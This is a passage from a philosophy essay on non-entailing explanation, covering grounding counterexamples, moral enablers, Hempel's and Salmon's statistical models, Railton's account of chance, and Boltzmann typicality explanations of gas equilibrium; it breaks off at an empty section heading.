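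If we added a narrower totality fact, that these are the only trees on campus, the ground would necessitate that all the campus trees are short. Skiles objects that this fact is itself an accidental generalisation, not a basic fact of the universe, and so needs a ground in turn. We could ground it in a complete inventory of what exists and of which things are trees on the campus. But then the fact that the Eiffel Tower is not a campus tree would help to ground the fact that the campus trees are short, which Skiles finds absurd. He also compares grounding with causing. He can cause every lamp in his office to be on by switching on both lamps, without causing there to be only two.

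Neither point seems decisive. The Eiffel Tower is an odd thing to mention, but someone who checked the generalisation by going through everything in the world would have to rule it out. And Skiles did all that was left to do with the lamps, but the result also required that there be no third lamp, switched off, behind the door.

Defenders of necessitation can also explain why the shorter explanation sounds complete. If two people see a fox and one asks why it is a vixen, "because it's female" is a good answer, even though being female does not fully ground being a vixen, because both people already know that the animal is a fox. Similarly, if someone asks why Xanthippe became a widow, "because Socrates died" is enough of an explanation for anyone who knows they were married. If his death were the full ground, it would be strange that many other men die without leaving a widow.

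Leuenberger (2013), in *Grounding and Necessity*, gives a different kind of counterexample, starting from physicalism. Physicalists hold that physical facts ground all others, including the fact that someone is experiencing red. Leuenberger imagines that God created the physical facts in seven days and then stopped, and that this was enough for there to be experiences of red. In another possible world, God returned on the eighth day and added "chromaplasm", a non-physical property that makes visual experience disappear. All the physical facts of our world hold there too, but nobody experiences red. Leuenberger concludes that physical facts can ground the experience without necessitating it, because what God might have done on the eighth day doesn't affect what grounds what in a world where he stopped on the seventh.

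Chromaplasm plays the same role as the tarpaulin on the lawn, and a physicalist can respond in the same way, by adding to the grounds the fact that there is nothing beyond the physical. Leuenberger replies with a dilemma. If this totality fact is basic, then some basic fact is neither physical nor grounded in physical facts, so physicalism is false. If it is derivative, it should not be indispensable in grounding anything. A physicalist might accept that the totality fact is basic but deny that this matters, because the fact adds no ingredient to the world and is only the fact that the list of ingredients is complete. Whether this view still counts as physicalism depends partly on how physicalism is defined.

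Leuenberger raises the same difficulty about fragility. The arrangement of a glass's molecules and the laws of nature seem to ground its fragility, but there could have been a fifth fundamental force that kept the glass from breaking.

In most of these cases, the two sides agree that the larger set of facts necessitates the outcome and the smaller set does not. They disagree about which set to call the "full ground". The dispute about Kitcher's electrons is different, because quantum mechanics provides no further fact that would guarantee the outcome. A philosopher could therefore hold that full grounds necessitate what they ground and still think that causes often don't necessitate their effects.

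### Promises that explain duties

If I promised to help you move house, my promise explains why I ought to help. But the promise does not guarantee the duty, because I would have had no duty to help if you had used threats to make me promise.

This case differs from one in which I must break the promise to save a life. There I still have a duty to help you, but a weightier duty overrides it. Philosophers call a duty that others can outweigh in this way a "pro tanto" duty. Threats prevent even the pro tanto duty from arising, so it does not follow from the promise alone.

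In *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, Väyrynen describes how Jonathan Dancy treats such cases in a 2004 book. Dancy calls the threats a "disabler" and their absence an "enabler", a condition that allows the promise to create the duty without being part of what creates it. Väyrynen finds the same structure in Kant's view that happiness is good only in someone with a good will. Pleasure or satisfaction with life may make happiness good, and the good will is a condition that must hold for them to do so. If enablers are not part of the full explanation, a full moral explanation need not entail what it explains.

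The rival view is that I ought to help you because I promised, you did not threaten me, the promise was not to do something immoral, and so on. This longer explanation entails the duty if someone can complete the list. Dancy's side can object that the absence of threats is no reason to help anyone. Most people you meet don't owe you help with your furniture, even though you have never threatened them. This objection is not conclusive, because part of a full explanation need not explain anything by itself. For example, an animal is a vixen because it is female and a fox, though being a fox does not make it a vixen by itself.

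Ferrari (2008), in *Explaining Right and Wrong*, places enablers one level up, in the explanation of why the promise explains the duty. This distinguishes the promise from the absence of threats, and Väyrynen says that even those who include both in the full explanation ought to account for that difference. A full explanation of the duty may well entail it if it must include whatever explains why the promise matters, but does not if it need only include what makes helping right. Väyrynen thinks our intuitions about this are shaky and leaves the question open.

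Adding a moral principle to the explanation would not solve the problem either. "One ought to keep one's promises", read as a law without exceptions, would entail the duty, but it is false if threats can cancel a promise. Some philosophers accept moral principles that allow exceptions, but an explanation that uses one still does not entail its conclusion.

The promise doesn't explain the duty by making it probable either. In a country where most promises are made under threat, given only that someone has made a promise, she probably has no duty to keep it. But if she promised freely, her promise explains her duty as well as it would anywhere else.

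## Explanation by high probability

Some scientific explanations seem to work by making an outcome probable, whereas a promise can explain a duty without making it probable. Hempel's example is John Jones, who had a severe streptococcal infection, took penicillin and recovered. Penicillin doesn't cure every such infection, so Jones's taking it doesn't entail that he recovered. But it cures a very high percentage of them, and Hempel held that this is enough for an explanation.

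### Hempel's inductive-statistical model

The explanation of Jones's recovery has two premises:

- The probability of recovering from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin is close to 1.
- Jones had a streptococcal infection and took penicillin.

The premises don't guarantee the conclusion that Jones recovered, but they make it "practically certain". Hempel calls such an argument an inductive-statistical explanation. He requires the probability to be close to 1 but sets no exact lower limit.

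Hempel insists that "practically certain" describes the link between the premises and the conclusion and is not part of the conclusion. His reason is that a statement can be practically certain only in relation to some body of evidence. We therefore can't deduce "It is practically certain that Jones recovered" and keep it when further evidence comes in.

The first premise is a statistical law that covers every case that could arise, not a record of how many past patients recovered. Similarly, a four-sided die can have a 1/4 chance of landing on a given face even if no one ever throws it. Even a statistical law with a probability of exactly 1 would not entail Jones's recovery, because on Hempel's reading it means only that, in a large number of cases, almost all patients recover.

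Statistical laws can also serve as premises in ordinary deductions. If a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and its tosses are independent, it follows that heads still has a probability of 1/2 after a long run of heads. This conclusion is about a probability, unlike the one about Jones, which is about a single event.

Some critics replied that a statistical law cannot explain an event that might still have failed to happen. Scriven complained that an event can "rattle around inside a network of statistical laws". Hempel answered that this objection would disqualify many explanations that scientists give. For example, if pure red-flowered peas are crossed with pure white-flowered ones, and their offspring are crossed with each other, the laws of genetics make it highly probable, but not certain, that about 75 per cent of a large sample of the next generation will have red flowers.

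### A true addition that reverses the support

Some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin. Suppose Jones had one. Patients with resistant strains very probably do not recover after taking penicillin, so a second argument of the same form makes it practically certain that Jones did not recover. Both arguments have true premises. Deductions can't conflict in this way, because true premises never entail both a statement and its denial.

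Coffa (1974) gives another case in *Hempel's ambiguity*. Suppose that, by statistical law, most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not. If Jones is a Texan philosopher, one argument explains why he is a millionaire and another explains why he isn't.

Hempel found it disquieting that we could explain an event equally readily whether or not it had occurred. To prevent this, he added the requirement of maximal specificity. Let K be the set of all statements that science accepts at the time. An explanation that cites the probability *r* of an outcome in some class of cases is acceptable only if K implies that the outcome has the same probability *r* in every narrower class to which K assigns the case being explained. Probabilities that follow from the mathematics of probability alone don't count. Without that exception, Hempel would have to reject every explanation of Jones's recovery,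 since we already know he recovered, and the probability of recovery among patients who recover is trivially 1.

Hempel's *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (1968) gives an example. Suppose that 90 per cent of carriers of the malaria parasite develop malaria. Jones carries the parasite, but he has one copy of the sickle-cell gene, and 95 per cent of people with one copy escape malaria, whether or not they carry the parasite. The 90 per cent figure can't explain why Jones fell ill, if he did, because he is known to belong to a narrower class in which only 5 per cent fall ill. The 95 per cent figure can explain why he stayed healthy, because adding that he carries the parasite doesn't change it.

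Two explanations with contradictory conclusions cannot both meet the requirement. If they did, each would give the right probability for the class that combines their descriptions, so the probabilities of falling ill and of staying healthy in that class would both be close to 1. This is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 1.

W. C. Humphreys objected that the requirement excludes nearly every statistical explanation. He argued that Jones also belongs to some group of four people, and the share of that group who stay healthy must be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so it cannot be 95 per cent. Hempel answered that statistical laws concern kinds of case that could recur indefinitely, so belonging to a particular group of four does not count.

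### Explanations that depend on what people know

Because the requirement refers to K, an argument can stop being an acceptable explanation when people learn more. Suppose Jones recovers despite his resistant strain. Before anyone discovers resistant strains, the penicillin explains his recovery. Afterwards it doesn't, although nothing about Jones has changed and no premise has turned out to be false. Hempel accepts this consequence. He says that a deductive explanation can be true whether or not anyone knows it, but a statistical explanation of a particular event is an explanation only relative to K.

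Deductive explanations also depend on evidence, since we need evidence to accept their premises. But new evidence can undermine a deductive explanation only by casting doubt on a premise, while it can undermine a statistical one even if we still accept all its premises.

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, counts this relativity and the demand for high probability as the two most troubling features of Hempel's model. When we ask why Jones recovered, we are asking about his body and the bacteria, not about the state of medical knowledge.

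A further problem is that the penicillin case may not be an inductive-statistical explanation. If hidden differences between patients determine who recovers, someone who knew all those differences could place Jones in a class in which everyone recovers or no one does. Railton argues that "nearly all patients recover" would then be a report of frequencies rather than a law, and he says that Hempel came to agree.

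### Making a difference to the probability

High probability is also not sufficient for explanation. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) describes Jones, who takes vitamin C for a cold and recovers within a week. Almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does almost everyone who doesn't, so the vitamin C doesn't explain the recovery. Requiring maximal specificity doesn't help, because it only excludes classes that are too wide, and the class of people who take vitamin C is too narrow.

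Salmon replaces high probability with statistical relevance. Within a class A, a property C is statistically relevant to B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his model in three parts. To explain why a member of A has B, we give:

- the probability of B in A;
- a division of A into subclasses with different probabilities of B, none of which any further relevant property divides, together with those probabilities;
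- the subclass to which this member belongs.

Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with streptococcal infections take penicillin and have an ordinary strain, and that 90 per cent of these recover quickly. Of the rest, who either have a resistant strain or take no penicillin, 40 per cent recover quickly. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. If no other property is relevant, we explain Jones's quick recovery by giving these three probabilities and saying which group he was in. If he was in the second group, saying so lowers the probability of his quick recovery from 0.7 to 0.4, but Salmon still counts this as an explanation, and he concludes that explanations are not arguments.

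Salmon calls a class homogeneous if it can't be divided further in a relevant way, except by a division that requires looking at the outcomes. Whether a class is homogeneous doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If people merely know of no further relevant division, he calls the class "epistemically homogeneous". An explanation of Jones's recovery that omits a relevant factor is therefore incomplete even before anyone discovers that factor.

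Salmon denies that a falling barometer helps explain a storm, even though it is statistically relevant to storms, because the drop in atmospheric pressure "screens off" the barometer. Once we know that the pressure has dropped over the whole area, the barometer makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. But if we know only that the barometer has fallen, learning about the pressure does change that probability.

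Peter Gärdenfors also asks what raises the probability of an event, but he treats that probability as a person's degree of belief. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (1980), he holds that an explanans must non-trivially raise the "belief value" of the explanandum, relative to a state of knowledge. As in Boutilier and Becher's theory, the person first sets aside the belief that the explanandum is true. If P⁻ gives the person's probabilities after that, A explains B for this person only if P⁻(B | A) is greater than P⁻(B). The increase must be non-trivial because otherwise B would explain itself by raising its own probability to 1.

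On this account, the same fact can explain an event to one person and not to another. For someone who knows only that Jones had an infection, learning that he took penicillin and had an ordinary strain raises the probability of a quick recovery from 0.7 to 0.9. For a doctor who already knew this, the probability does not rise, because her P⁻ already takes it into account. But it would be odd to conclude that she cannot explain the recovery. A defender can say that she already has the explanation and that Gärdenfors is describing what makes an answer informative to the person who asks.

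In other theories, how good an explanation is doesn't depend on who hears it once the question is fixed. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that James Woodward's account uses context only to fix which alternatives the question contrasts. In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor rejects degrees of belief altogether, because people's expectations don't explain why coins land tails. Ten tosses of a fair coin very probably give at least one tail, and for Mellor this probability comes from a property of the coin. His objection is hard to answer if an explanation has to report what brought the event about, but it has less force against Gärdenfors if the aim is to say what removes a person's puzzlement.

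### Deducing the chance

Railton keeps the deduction but changes its conclusion. He considers a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle during a short interval, such as a particular minute. His explanation has four steps:

1. Derive from quantum theory the law that every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup> of emitting an alpha particle in any period of length *t*, unless outside radiation disturbs it. Here λ is a constant for uranium-238.
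2. State that this was a uranium-238 nucleus and that no outside radiation disturbed it.
3. Deduce that it had this probability of emitting an alpha particle during that minute.
4. Add in parentheses that it did.

A uranium-238 nucleus lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so the probability that it decays in a given minute is about 3 in 10<sup>16</sup>. The derivation in the first step shows how the decay is possible. The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, while the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. In classical physics the particle could not escape, but in quantum theory it has a small chance of tunnelling through.

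The deduction establishes only the chance that the decay would occur. The fourth step states that it did occur, but this does not follow from the other steps. If we treated that step as a premise, the explanation would entail the decay only trivially, because every statement entails itself.

His model does not need a requirement of maximal specificity, so whether an explanation is correct no longer depends on K. Suppose physicists found that uranium-238 nuclei come in two kinds with different chances of decay. The old explanation would then be wrong because its law was false, not because it was insufficiently specific.

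Railton's model is limited to events that really happen by chance. If hidden causes determine who recovers from an infection, the model offers no explanation of Jones's recovery. The model also requires single events to have objective probabilities, and Railton admits that the usual account of these, as physical tendencies or "propensities", is notoriously unclear. Where there is real chance, it affects many events. Even opening the only circuit to a lamp does not guarantee that it goes out, because enough radioactive decays nearby at the right moment could keep it glowing. Railton therefore accepts that almost every explanation of a particular event is probabilistic.

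### Do probable outcomes have better explanations?

Paresis is a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and only a small percentage of them get it. Untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis but leaves it low, so on Hempel's model it can't by itself explain why a patient has paresis. Salmon holds that untreated syphilis does explain it, because it distinguishes people who run some risk of paresis from people who run none.

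Hempel can reply to the paresis example as he does to a case of skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation explains some skin cancers, although many people exposed to it stay healthy. He suggests that the full explanation includes the premise that the patient was sensitive to radiation, even if the cancer is our only evidence for this. The explanation is not circular, because the cancer is evidence for a premise and is not itself a premise. Similarly, some unknown susceptibility might combine with syphilis to guarantee paresis.

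That reply is not available for radioactive decay. Salmon imagines an alloy of uranium-238 and lead-206 in which exactly one atom decays during a certain minute. If we ask why that atom decayed, the answer that it was uranium is informative, because lead-206 is stable. Yet the decay was extremely improbable, and quantum mechanics provides no hidden susceptibility that would make it more probable.

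An improbable event is likely to happen at least once if there are enough chances for it. Someone who throws two dice 25 times, for example, will more likely than not get a double six. In the same way, we can explain why uranium atoms decay now and then, but as Salmon says, this doesn't explain why a particular atom decayed when it did.

Richard Jeffrey argued that when an outcome is a matter of chance, we understand it by understanding the process that produced it, whatever the outcome is. Railton supports this with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's model, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. The model also can't explain why the wheel stopped at a particular red stop, since each has a probability of only 1/100, even though the wheel has to stop at one of them to land on red. A lottery is similar, since every ticket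 is likely to lose but one wins. Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that we could safely treat them as certain in any decision. Railton rejects the exception because we can sensibly ignore tiny chances when deciding what to do, but not when explaining what happened.

If the same account of the wheel is given for both red and black, it doesn't seem to explain why one came up rather than the other. But this objection also applies to the explanation of red, since a chance of 0.99 still leaves black possible. Anyone who accepts it should agree with Kitcher, who said the same of the electrons. Hempel's position is hard to defend against both Kitcher and those who think black can be explained too. If an explanation may leave the alternative possible, Hempel needs another reason to require a high probability. His reason is that an explanation should show that the event was to be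 expected on the basis of laws. Salmon reports Railton's reply that this combines two demands, lawfulness and expectability, which conflict in cases such as radioactive decay.

In *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, Strevens (2000) defends the importance of high probability by appealing to statistical physics, which explains the behaviour of large systems through the motions of their many particles. He argues that physicists' explanatory practice, past and present, conflicts with the view that the size of a probability makes no difference to how well it explains. When a gas spreads through a room, for example, we want to know why it was overwhelmingly likely to spread, not just that it had some chance of spreading. Alternatively, we might want to know why spreading was typical, a weaker claim that needs no exact probabilities. Strevens thinks the opposing view became popular because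 philosophers had too simple a picture of probabilistic processes and assumed that all probabilistic explanations have the same form. He accepts that improbable events have explanations, but thinks these explanations are worse.

*A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* replies that biology is a better test, and that biologists favoured theories for giving outcomes the correct probabilities, which were not always high. In Hempel's pea example, each plant in the last generation has a 1/4 chance of having white flowers. That probability is correct, even though it makes white flowers improbable for any given plant. It also makes it highly probable that about a quarter of a large sample will have white flowers. So high probability may matter for explaining the pattern but not for explaining a single plant.

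The history of which theories scientists accepted is also only indirect evidence about explanation, because scientists may have accepted a theory for the support it gained by making the observations probable. Railton warns against confusing a good explanation with good evidence that the explanation is true. Strevens's case is strongest for the behaviour of large systems. It does little to show that a wheel's stop on red has a better explanation than its stop on black.

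Deductivists avoid the dispute by denying that either stop has an explanation if the wheel is truly random. They consider Railton's explanation of the decay complete after three steps, which explain why the nucleus had a certain chance of decaying; the fourth only reports that it decayed. For cases such as Jones's, where hidden causes may settle the outcome, *Indeterministic Explanation I* offers a deductive model of explanations that only appear statistical.

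Railton answers that the decay didn't have to happen, so his account doesn't explain why it had to. In his view, anyone who demands a reason why this chance came true is asking for chance events that are not matters of chance. He adds that the fourth step is useful because the fact that the nucleus decayed can help explain a mark on a nearby photographic plate. Deductivists can accept this, because an unexplained event can still explain something else.

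Both sides accept the same law and the same chance of decay, and both deny that there is a hidden cause. They disagree about whether this information explains why this uranium atom decayed. We can explain why it decayed and a lead atom beside it didn't, because only the uranium atom could decay. But if someone asks why it decayed and another uranium atom didn't, Railton can say only that it happened by chance.

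## Explanation by typicality

In classical mechanics, the exact positions and velocities of the particles in a gas determine everything it will do. Yet physicists can explain why a gas spreads through a box without knowing where any of its particles are. They argue that it would have spread from almost any arrangement its particles could have started in. Ludwig Boltzmann developed this explanation in the late nineteenth century, and Goldstein defends it as basically correct.

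### Boltzmann's explanation of why a gas spreads

Suppose a partition holds a gas in the left half of a box. When someone removes the partition, the gas soon fills the box evenly, and nobody ever sees it gather on the left again.

A microstate of the gas is a complete list of its particles' positions and momenta. Three numbers specify each particle's position and three specify its momentum, so a microstate of N particles is a point in a space of 6N dimensions, called phase space. Since the gas's energy is constant, only microstates with that energy matter.

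A macrostate is a set of microstates that look the same to someone who cannot see single particles. To define macrostates, we divide a particle's possible positions and momenta into cells too small to notice but large enough to hold many particles. Two microstates belong to the same macrostate if they have roughly the same number of particles in each cell. In the macrostate called equilibrium, the gas is spread evenly through the box.

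Macrostates differ enormously in volume. Removing the partition doubles the space available to each particle, so with 10<sup>20</sup> particles, the volume of the available phase space grows by a factor of 2<sup>10<sup>20</sup></sup>. Goldstein treats this as of order 10<sup>10<sup>20</sup></sup>, because the choice between base 2 and base 10 hardly matters with exponents this large. Boltzmann defined the entropy of a gas as S = k log |Γ|, where |Γ| is the volume of its macrostate and k is a constant. Equilibrium has by far the largest volume and therefore the highest entropy.

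A smaller example shows how large a majority of arrangements are nearly even. Suppose we place each of a million particles independently in the left or right half of the box, and count all 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible arrangements equally. By Hoeffding's inequality, the proportion of N particles on the left differs from 1/2 by more than *d* in at most a fraction 2 exp(−2N*d*²) of the arrangements. With N = 1,000,000 and *d* = 0.01, the share of arrangements more than one percentage point away from an even split is therefore at most 2 exp(−200), or about 3 × 10<sup>−87</sup>. The share is much larger with fewer particles, at about 4 per cent for 10,000 and about half for 1,000.

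There are far more microstates in which the gas is evenly spread than microstates in which it isn't, and Goldstein argues that the motion would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep the gas away from the evenly spread ones for long. Nothing pulls the gas towards equilibrium, and the laws of motion don't favour any particular evenly spread microstate over any other microstate.

### The exceptions that Loschmidt and Zermelo found

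At first Boltzmann seemed to claim more than this. In 1872 he wrote that a quantity H, the negative of the entropy, "must necessarily decrease". If so, the laws of motion and the fact that the gas started on the left would entail that it spreads. Hubert recounts that Boltzmann knew of possible exceptions as early as 1868, but corrected his proof only in 1877, after the physicist Josef Loschmidt objected.

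Loschmidt pointed out that the laws of motion work equally well in reverse. Suppose a gas has just spread from the left half of the box, and the velocity of every particle is then reversed. The particles retrace their paths, and the gas gathers on the left again. Before it does so, it looks like any other evenly spread gas. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo later raised another objection, based on a theorem of Henri Poincaré's. The theorem implies that almost every microstate with the gas on the left will eventually lead back to such a microstate.

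Boltzmann replied that these exceptions exist but are extremely rare. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of 1,000 ones is possible and concludes that his dice must be loaded because he has never seen such a run. Goldstein estimates that the gas would take around 10<sup>10<sup>20</sup></sup> years to return, a number so large that it makes no real difference whether the unit is years or seconds.

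Goldstein states a general criterion for such explanations. Let E be the set of initial conditions from which a phenomenon does not occur. Let μ be a typicality measure, which assigns sizes to sets of initial conditions and gives the set of all initial conditions size 1. The phenomenon has been explained if μ(E) ≪ 1, meaning that E is small enough to ignore. Loschmidt and Zermelo showed that E is not empty. An explanation that entailed the phenomenon would require E to be empty, whereas Goldstein's criterion requires only that E be small.

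Part of the explanation can still be deductive. The laws of motion and the volumes of the macrostates may entail that almost all microstates lead to spreading, just as facts about the sprinkler entailed that the grass got wet on at least 28 mornings in June. But the laws and volumes don't entail that this particular gas spreads.

A deductivist such as Kitcher can point out that the gas's exact microstate and the laws of motion also explain its behavior, and do entail it. But for 10<sup>20</sup> particles, that explanation would include 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> numbers, which alone would not show that almost any other numbers would have led to the same result. Someone who asks why gases don't gather in corners probably wants to know this more than the numbers.

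### Wilhelm's theory

According to Hubert, the physicist Hugh Everett was apparently the first to use "typical" in this sense in physics, in 1957. The philosopher Isaac Wilhelm, who wrote *Typical*, has since developed a general theory of typicality.

Wilhelm's *Typicality First* (2025) defines when a property P is typical in a set Γ, relative to a measure M. Let Γ<sub>P</sub> be the set of members of Γ that have P. Then P is typical in Γ if and only if M(Γ<sub>P</sub>) is very close to M(Γ). For the gas, Γ is the set of its possible microstates, and P is the property of evolving to equilibrium fairly quickly.

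Crane and Wilhelm (2019), in *The Logic of Typicality*, make "very close" more precise by setting a threshold ε. A statement is typical if the share of possibilities in which it is false is smaller than ε. They think the right value of ε depends on the context. It may be as low as 10<sup>−100</sup> when physicists discuss gases, but 10<sup>−4</sup> when biologists discuss how cells transport sodium, because cells fail more often. They also allow definitions that don't use measures. For example, real numbers are typically irrational in the sense that the set of exceptions, the rational numbers, is infinite but smaller than the set of real numbers.

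Some may find typicality too vague for science, since no fixed number separates "almost all" from "most". Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, answers that "tall" and "bald" are vague too, yet we can still tell that many people are tall or bald. This answer seems right for gases, where the exceptions are negligible on any reasonable threshold ε. It is less reassuring for cells with a failure rate near 10<sup>−4</sup>, because a small change in ε could decide whether there is a typicality explanation.

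Hubert also observes that Wilhelm's schema for typicality explanations resembles Hempel's deductive-nomological model. An explanation of this shape for the gas would run:

- Gases that start in this macrostate typically spread.
- This gas started in this macrostate.
- So this gas spread.

The first premise takes the place of Hempel's law. But it allows exceptions, so the premises don't entail the conclusion.

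According to Wilhelm, such an argument explains partly because it gives us reason to expect the outcome. In *Typical*, he holds that people are rationally required to expect what is typical. A typicality explanation would then meet Hempel's demand that an explanation show the outcome was to be expected. But meeting that demand isn't enough to explain an outcome, as the case of the barometer and the storm showed.

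### Whether typicality is just high probability

Defenders of explanation by typicality deny that "typical" only means "very probable". If it did, explanations by typicality would be Hempel's statistical explanations under another name. For Goldstein, a typicality measure serves only to show which sets of exceptions are small enough to ignore. It makes no sense to ask what it means for a set to have typicality 1/2, or how this differs from 3/4. The difference between probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4, however, matters a great deal, for instance to someone placing a bet.

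Wilhelm adds that typicality is about how large a set is, while probability is about how likely an event is. Badino illustrates the difference in *How Typical!* with a box of balls. We can count the black balls in the box without knowing how anyone will draw from it, but the probability of drawing a black ball depends on the method of drawing. If 999 balls are black and one is white, the balls are typically black. But if the white ball lies on top and people always take the top ball, the probability of drawing a black one is zero.

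Typicality and probability also guide belief differently. In *The Typical Principle* (2025), Wilhelm argues that if you know something is typically true, given your evidence, you should believe it. Philosophers usually connect probability with degrees of belief instead. If you know that an event has a chance of 0.7, and have no evidence to the contrary, your confidence that it will happen should be 0.7.

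*Typicality First* applies the distinction to the law of large numbers. Consider all the infinite sequences of heads and tails that a fair coin could produce. For each toss, the usual measure gives size 1/2 to the set of sequences in which that toss lands heads. It follows that the sequences in which the proportion of heads approaches 1/2 form a set of size 1. On one reading, the law means that the frequency of heads will, with probability 1, equal the probability of heads. Wilhelm prefers to read it as a fact about size, namely that the frequency equals the probability in nearly all the sequences, because, he argues, mathematicians designed measures to express the sizes of sets. This argument is not conclusive, since people now use the same mathematics for probabilities, and Wilhelm allows that someone might adapt it to support the other reading.

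The difference between typicality and high probability matters more for Hubert, because he defines probabilities as typical long-run frequencies. If typicality were high probability, his definition would be circular. Hemmo and Shenker, by contrast, defend probability over typicality in deterministic theories in *Probability and Typicality in Deterministic Physics*.

Typicality seems to have an advantage over probability when the system is the whole universe. Nobody drew the universe's initial microstate at random, so it is unclear what it would mean to call that microstate probable, but we can still compare the sizes of sets of microstates. However, what we should expect also depends on how a draw is made. Even if almost all the balls in the box are black, we have no reason to expect a black one if we know that people always take the white one. A defender of typicality therefore has to explain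 why the size of a set matters to what actually happens.

### The choice of measure

Whether the exceptions are few depends on how we measure them. By volume, the microstates in which a gas is uneven are a tiny fraction of all microstates. But we could instead use a measure that gives the set of uneven microstates size 1 and the set of even ones size 0, and then gases would typically be uneven. Wilhelm describes a measure that assigns 1 to every set containing one particular possible world where electrons are positively charged, and 0 to every other set. By that measure, electrons are typically positively charged. Typicality explains nothing if people may choose whichever measure gives the result they want.

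Wilhelm responds by restricting the set to physically possible worlds and the measures to those that the physical laws invoke. Goldstein requires the measure to be natural, so that people could have agreed on it before they considered the phenomenon. He adds that it should normally be stationary, meaning that a set of microstates keeps its size as the microstates evolve. Volume in phase space meets this condition in classical mechanics. The measure that favours uneven microstates does not, because most uneven microstates soon evolve into even ones.

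Stationarity doesn't exclude every contrived measure, though. Boltzmann noticed that if the particles move back and forth along a single straight line, the gas may never reach equilibrium. A measure spread evenly over the microstates that such a gas passes through would be stationary, but it would make equilibrium atypical. Goldstein therefore still has to require that the measure be natural, and he doesn't define "natural" exactly.

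Another reply is that the choice of measure hardly matters. Hubert writes that the same behaviour is typical on every measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to volume, meaning that it gives size 0 to every set with zero volume. This is true when the exceptions have zero volume, but the uneven microstates of a gas have a tiny, nonzero volume. The measure that counts only uneven microstates can also be absolutely continuous, if the size it gives each set is the fraction of the uneven microstates' volume that lies in that set.

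A more modest version of the reply works. Suppose a measure never gives any set more than K times its share of the volume. Goldstein puts the uneven microstates' share of the volume at about 10<sup>−10<sup>20</sup></sup>, so this measure gives them at most K times that, which is negligible even if K is 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. To make uneven gases typical, a measure would have to give the uneven microstates about 10<sup>10<sup>20</sup></sup> times their share of the volume. The explanation is therefore robust for gases, though not for typicality facts with a threshold of 10<sup>−4</sup>.

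A similar question arises for coins, because a bent coin needs a different measure from a fair one. For a coin that favours heads, the right measure might give the set of sequences that begin with heads a size of 2/3. If we chose 2/3 only because the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, it would be hard to see how the measure could explain that frequency.

Wilhelm offers two ways to justify the measure for a given coin. The first is that the physics of tossing may produce it. For a fair coin, almost any reasonable distribution over the features that affect a toss, such as how fast the coin spins, leads to equal shares of heads and tails. This justification assumes little, but it works only for systems with suitable dynamics. The second is that sets of physical possibilities have objective sizes, which the right measure captures. This justification covers nearly all chancy systems, but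 it requires a new kind of physical fact.

According to Badino, Hemmo and Shenker propose working in the opposite direction, by fitting the measure to observed frequencies. This gives the measure an empirical basis, but it strengthens the worry about circularity if we then use the measure to explain the same frequencies, though we could still use it to explain other frequencies.

### The part that motion plays

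Counting microstates does not by itself show how a gas moves. If the laws of nature kept every particle still, equilibrium would still take up the same enormous volume of phase space, but a gas in the left half of its container would stay there. The philosopher Roman Frigg argues that an explanation by typicality therefore needs a premise about how the particles move.

Badino accepts this and reconstructs the explanation with two premises. The first is that microstates typically belong to equilibrium. The second is that the gas's Hamiltonian, the function that gives its energy and determines how it moves, typically produces motions with a further property. That property must connect the volumes of macrostates with what the gas does over time, and physicists and philosophers disagree about what it is.

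Frigg and Charlotte Werndl proposed epsilon-ergodicity. Roughly, a gas has this property if its state moves through nearly all of its phase space and spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume. They argue that the property is typical among a class of Hamiltonians that describe forces between particles. They use a topological definition of "typical" because sets of Hamiltonians have no standard measure.

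Goldstein's view of ergodicity is much less favourable. A gas would need at least 10<sup>10<sup>20</sup></sup> years to pass through all of its phase space, so the fact that it eventually does can't explain why it fills a box within minutes. This is a strong objection to using ergodicity alone. Epsilon-ergodicity might explain why a gas spends most of its time in equilibrium, but not why it gets there so soon.

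The physicist Joel Lebowitz suggested that gases behave as they do unless there is a "grand conspiracy" among their particles. Badino finds this circular, because it seems we can only define a non-conspiratorial motion as one that doesn't keep the gas in a small region of phase space, which is what we wanted to explain. He thinks chaos is a more promising answer. The motions that keep a gas out of equilibrium are unstable, so the slightest disturbance ends them. Lebowitz compared this to a puzzle in which a player tries to roll a metal ball into a small hole. Getting the ball in takes very precise movements, but almost any movement gets it out.

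Badino also argues that the first premise contains causal information and is not just a count. He uses James Woodward's account, on which a cause is something we could change in order to change the effect. If we fixed the particles of a gas in place one by one, equilibrium would lose its huge advantage in volume as fewer particles remained free to move. The gas's behaviour therefore depends partly on the number of free particles. For Badino, this number gives the phase space a "causal structure", which makes equilibrium highly expectable but does not specify the path the gas takes. His causal reading answers the complaint that volumes are mere geometry, but the explanation still needs a premise about motion.

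Wilhelm's definition already takes the particles' motion into account. If P is the property of evolving to equilibrium quickly, we can't show that P is typical without showing how the microstates evolve. If the particles did not move, P would not be typical. Frigg is therefore asking for evidence that the main premise of typicality explanations is true, which does not count against such explanations in general. Badino thought that an exact account of the required motions could not yet be given.

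### The improbable beginning

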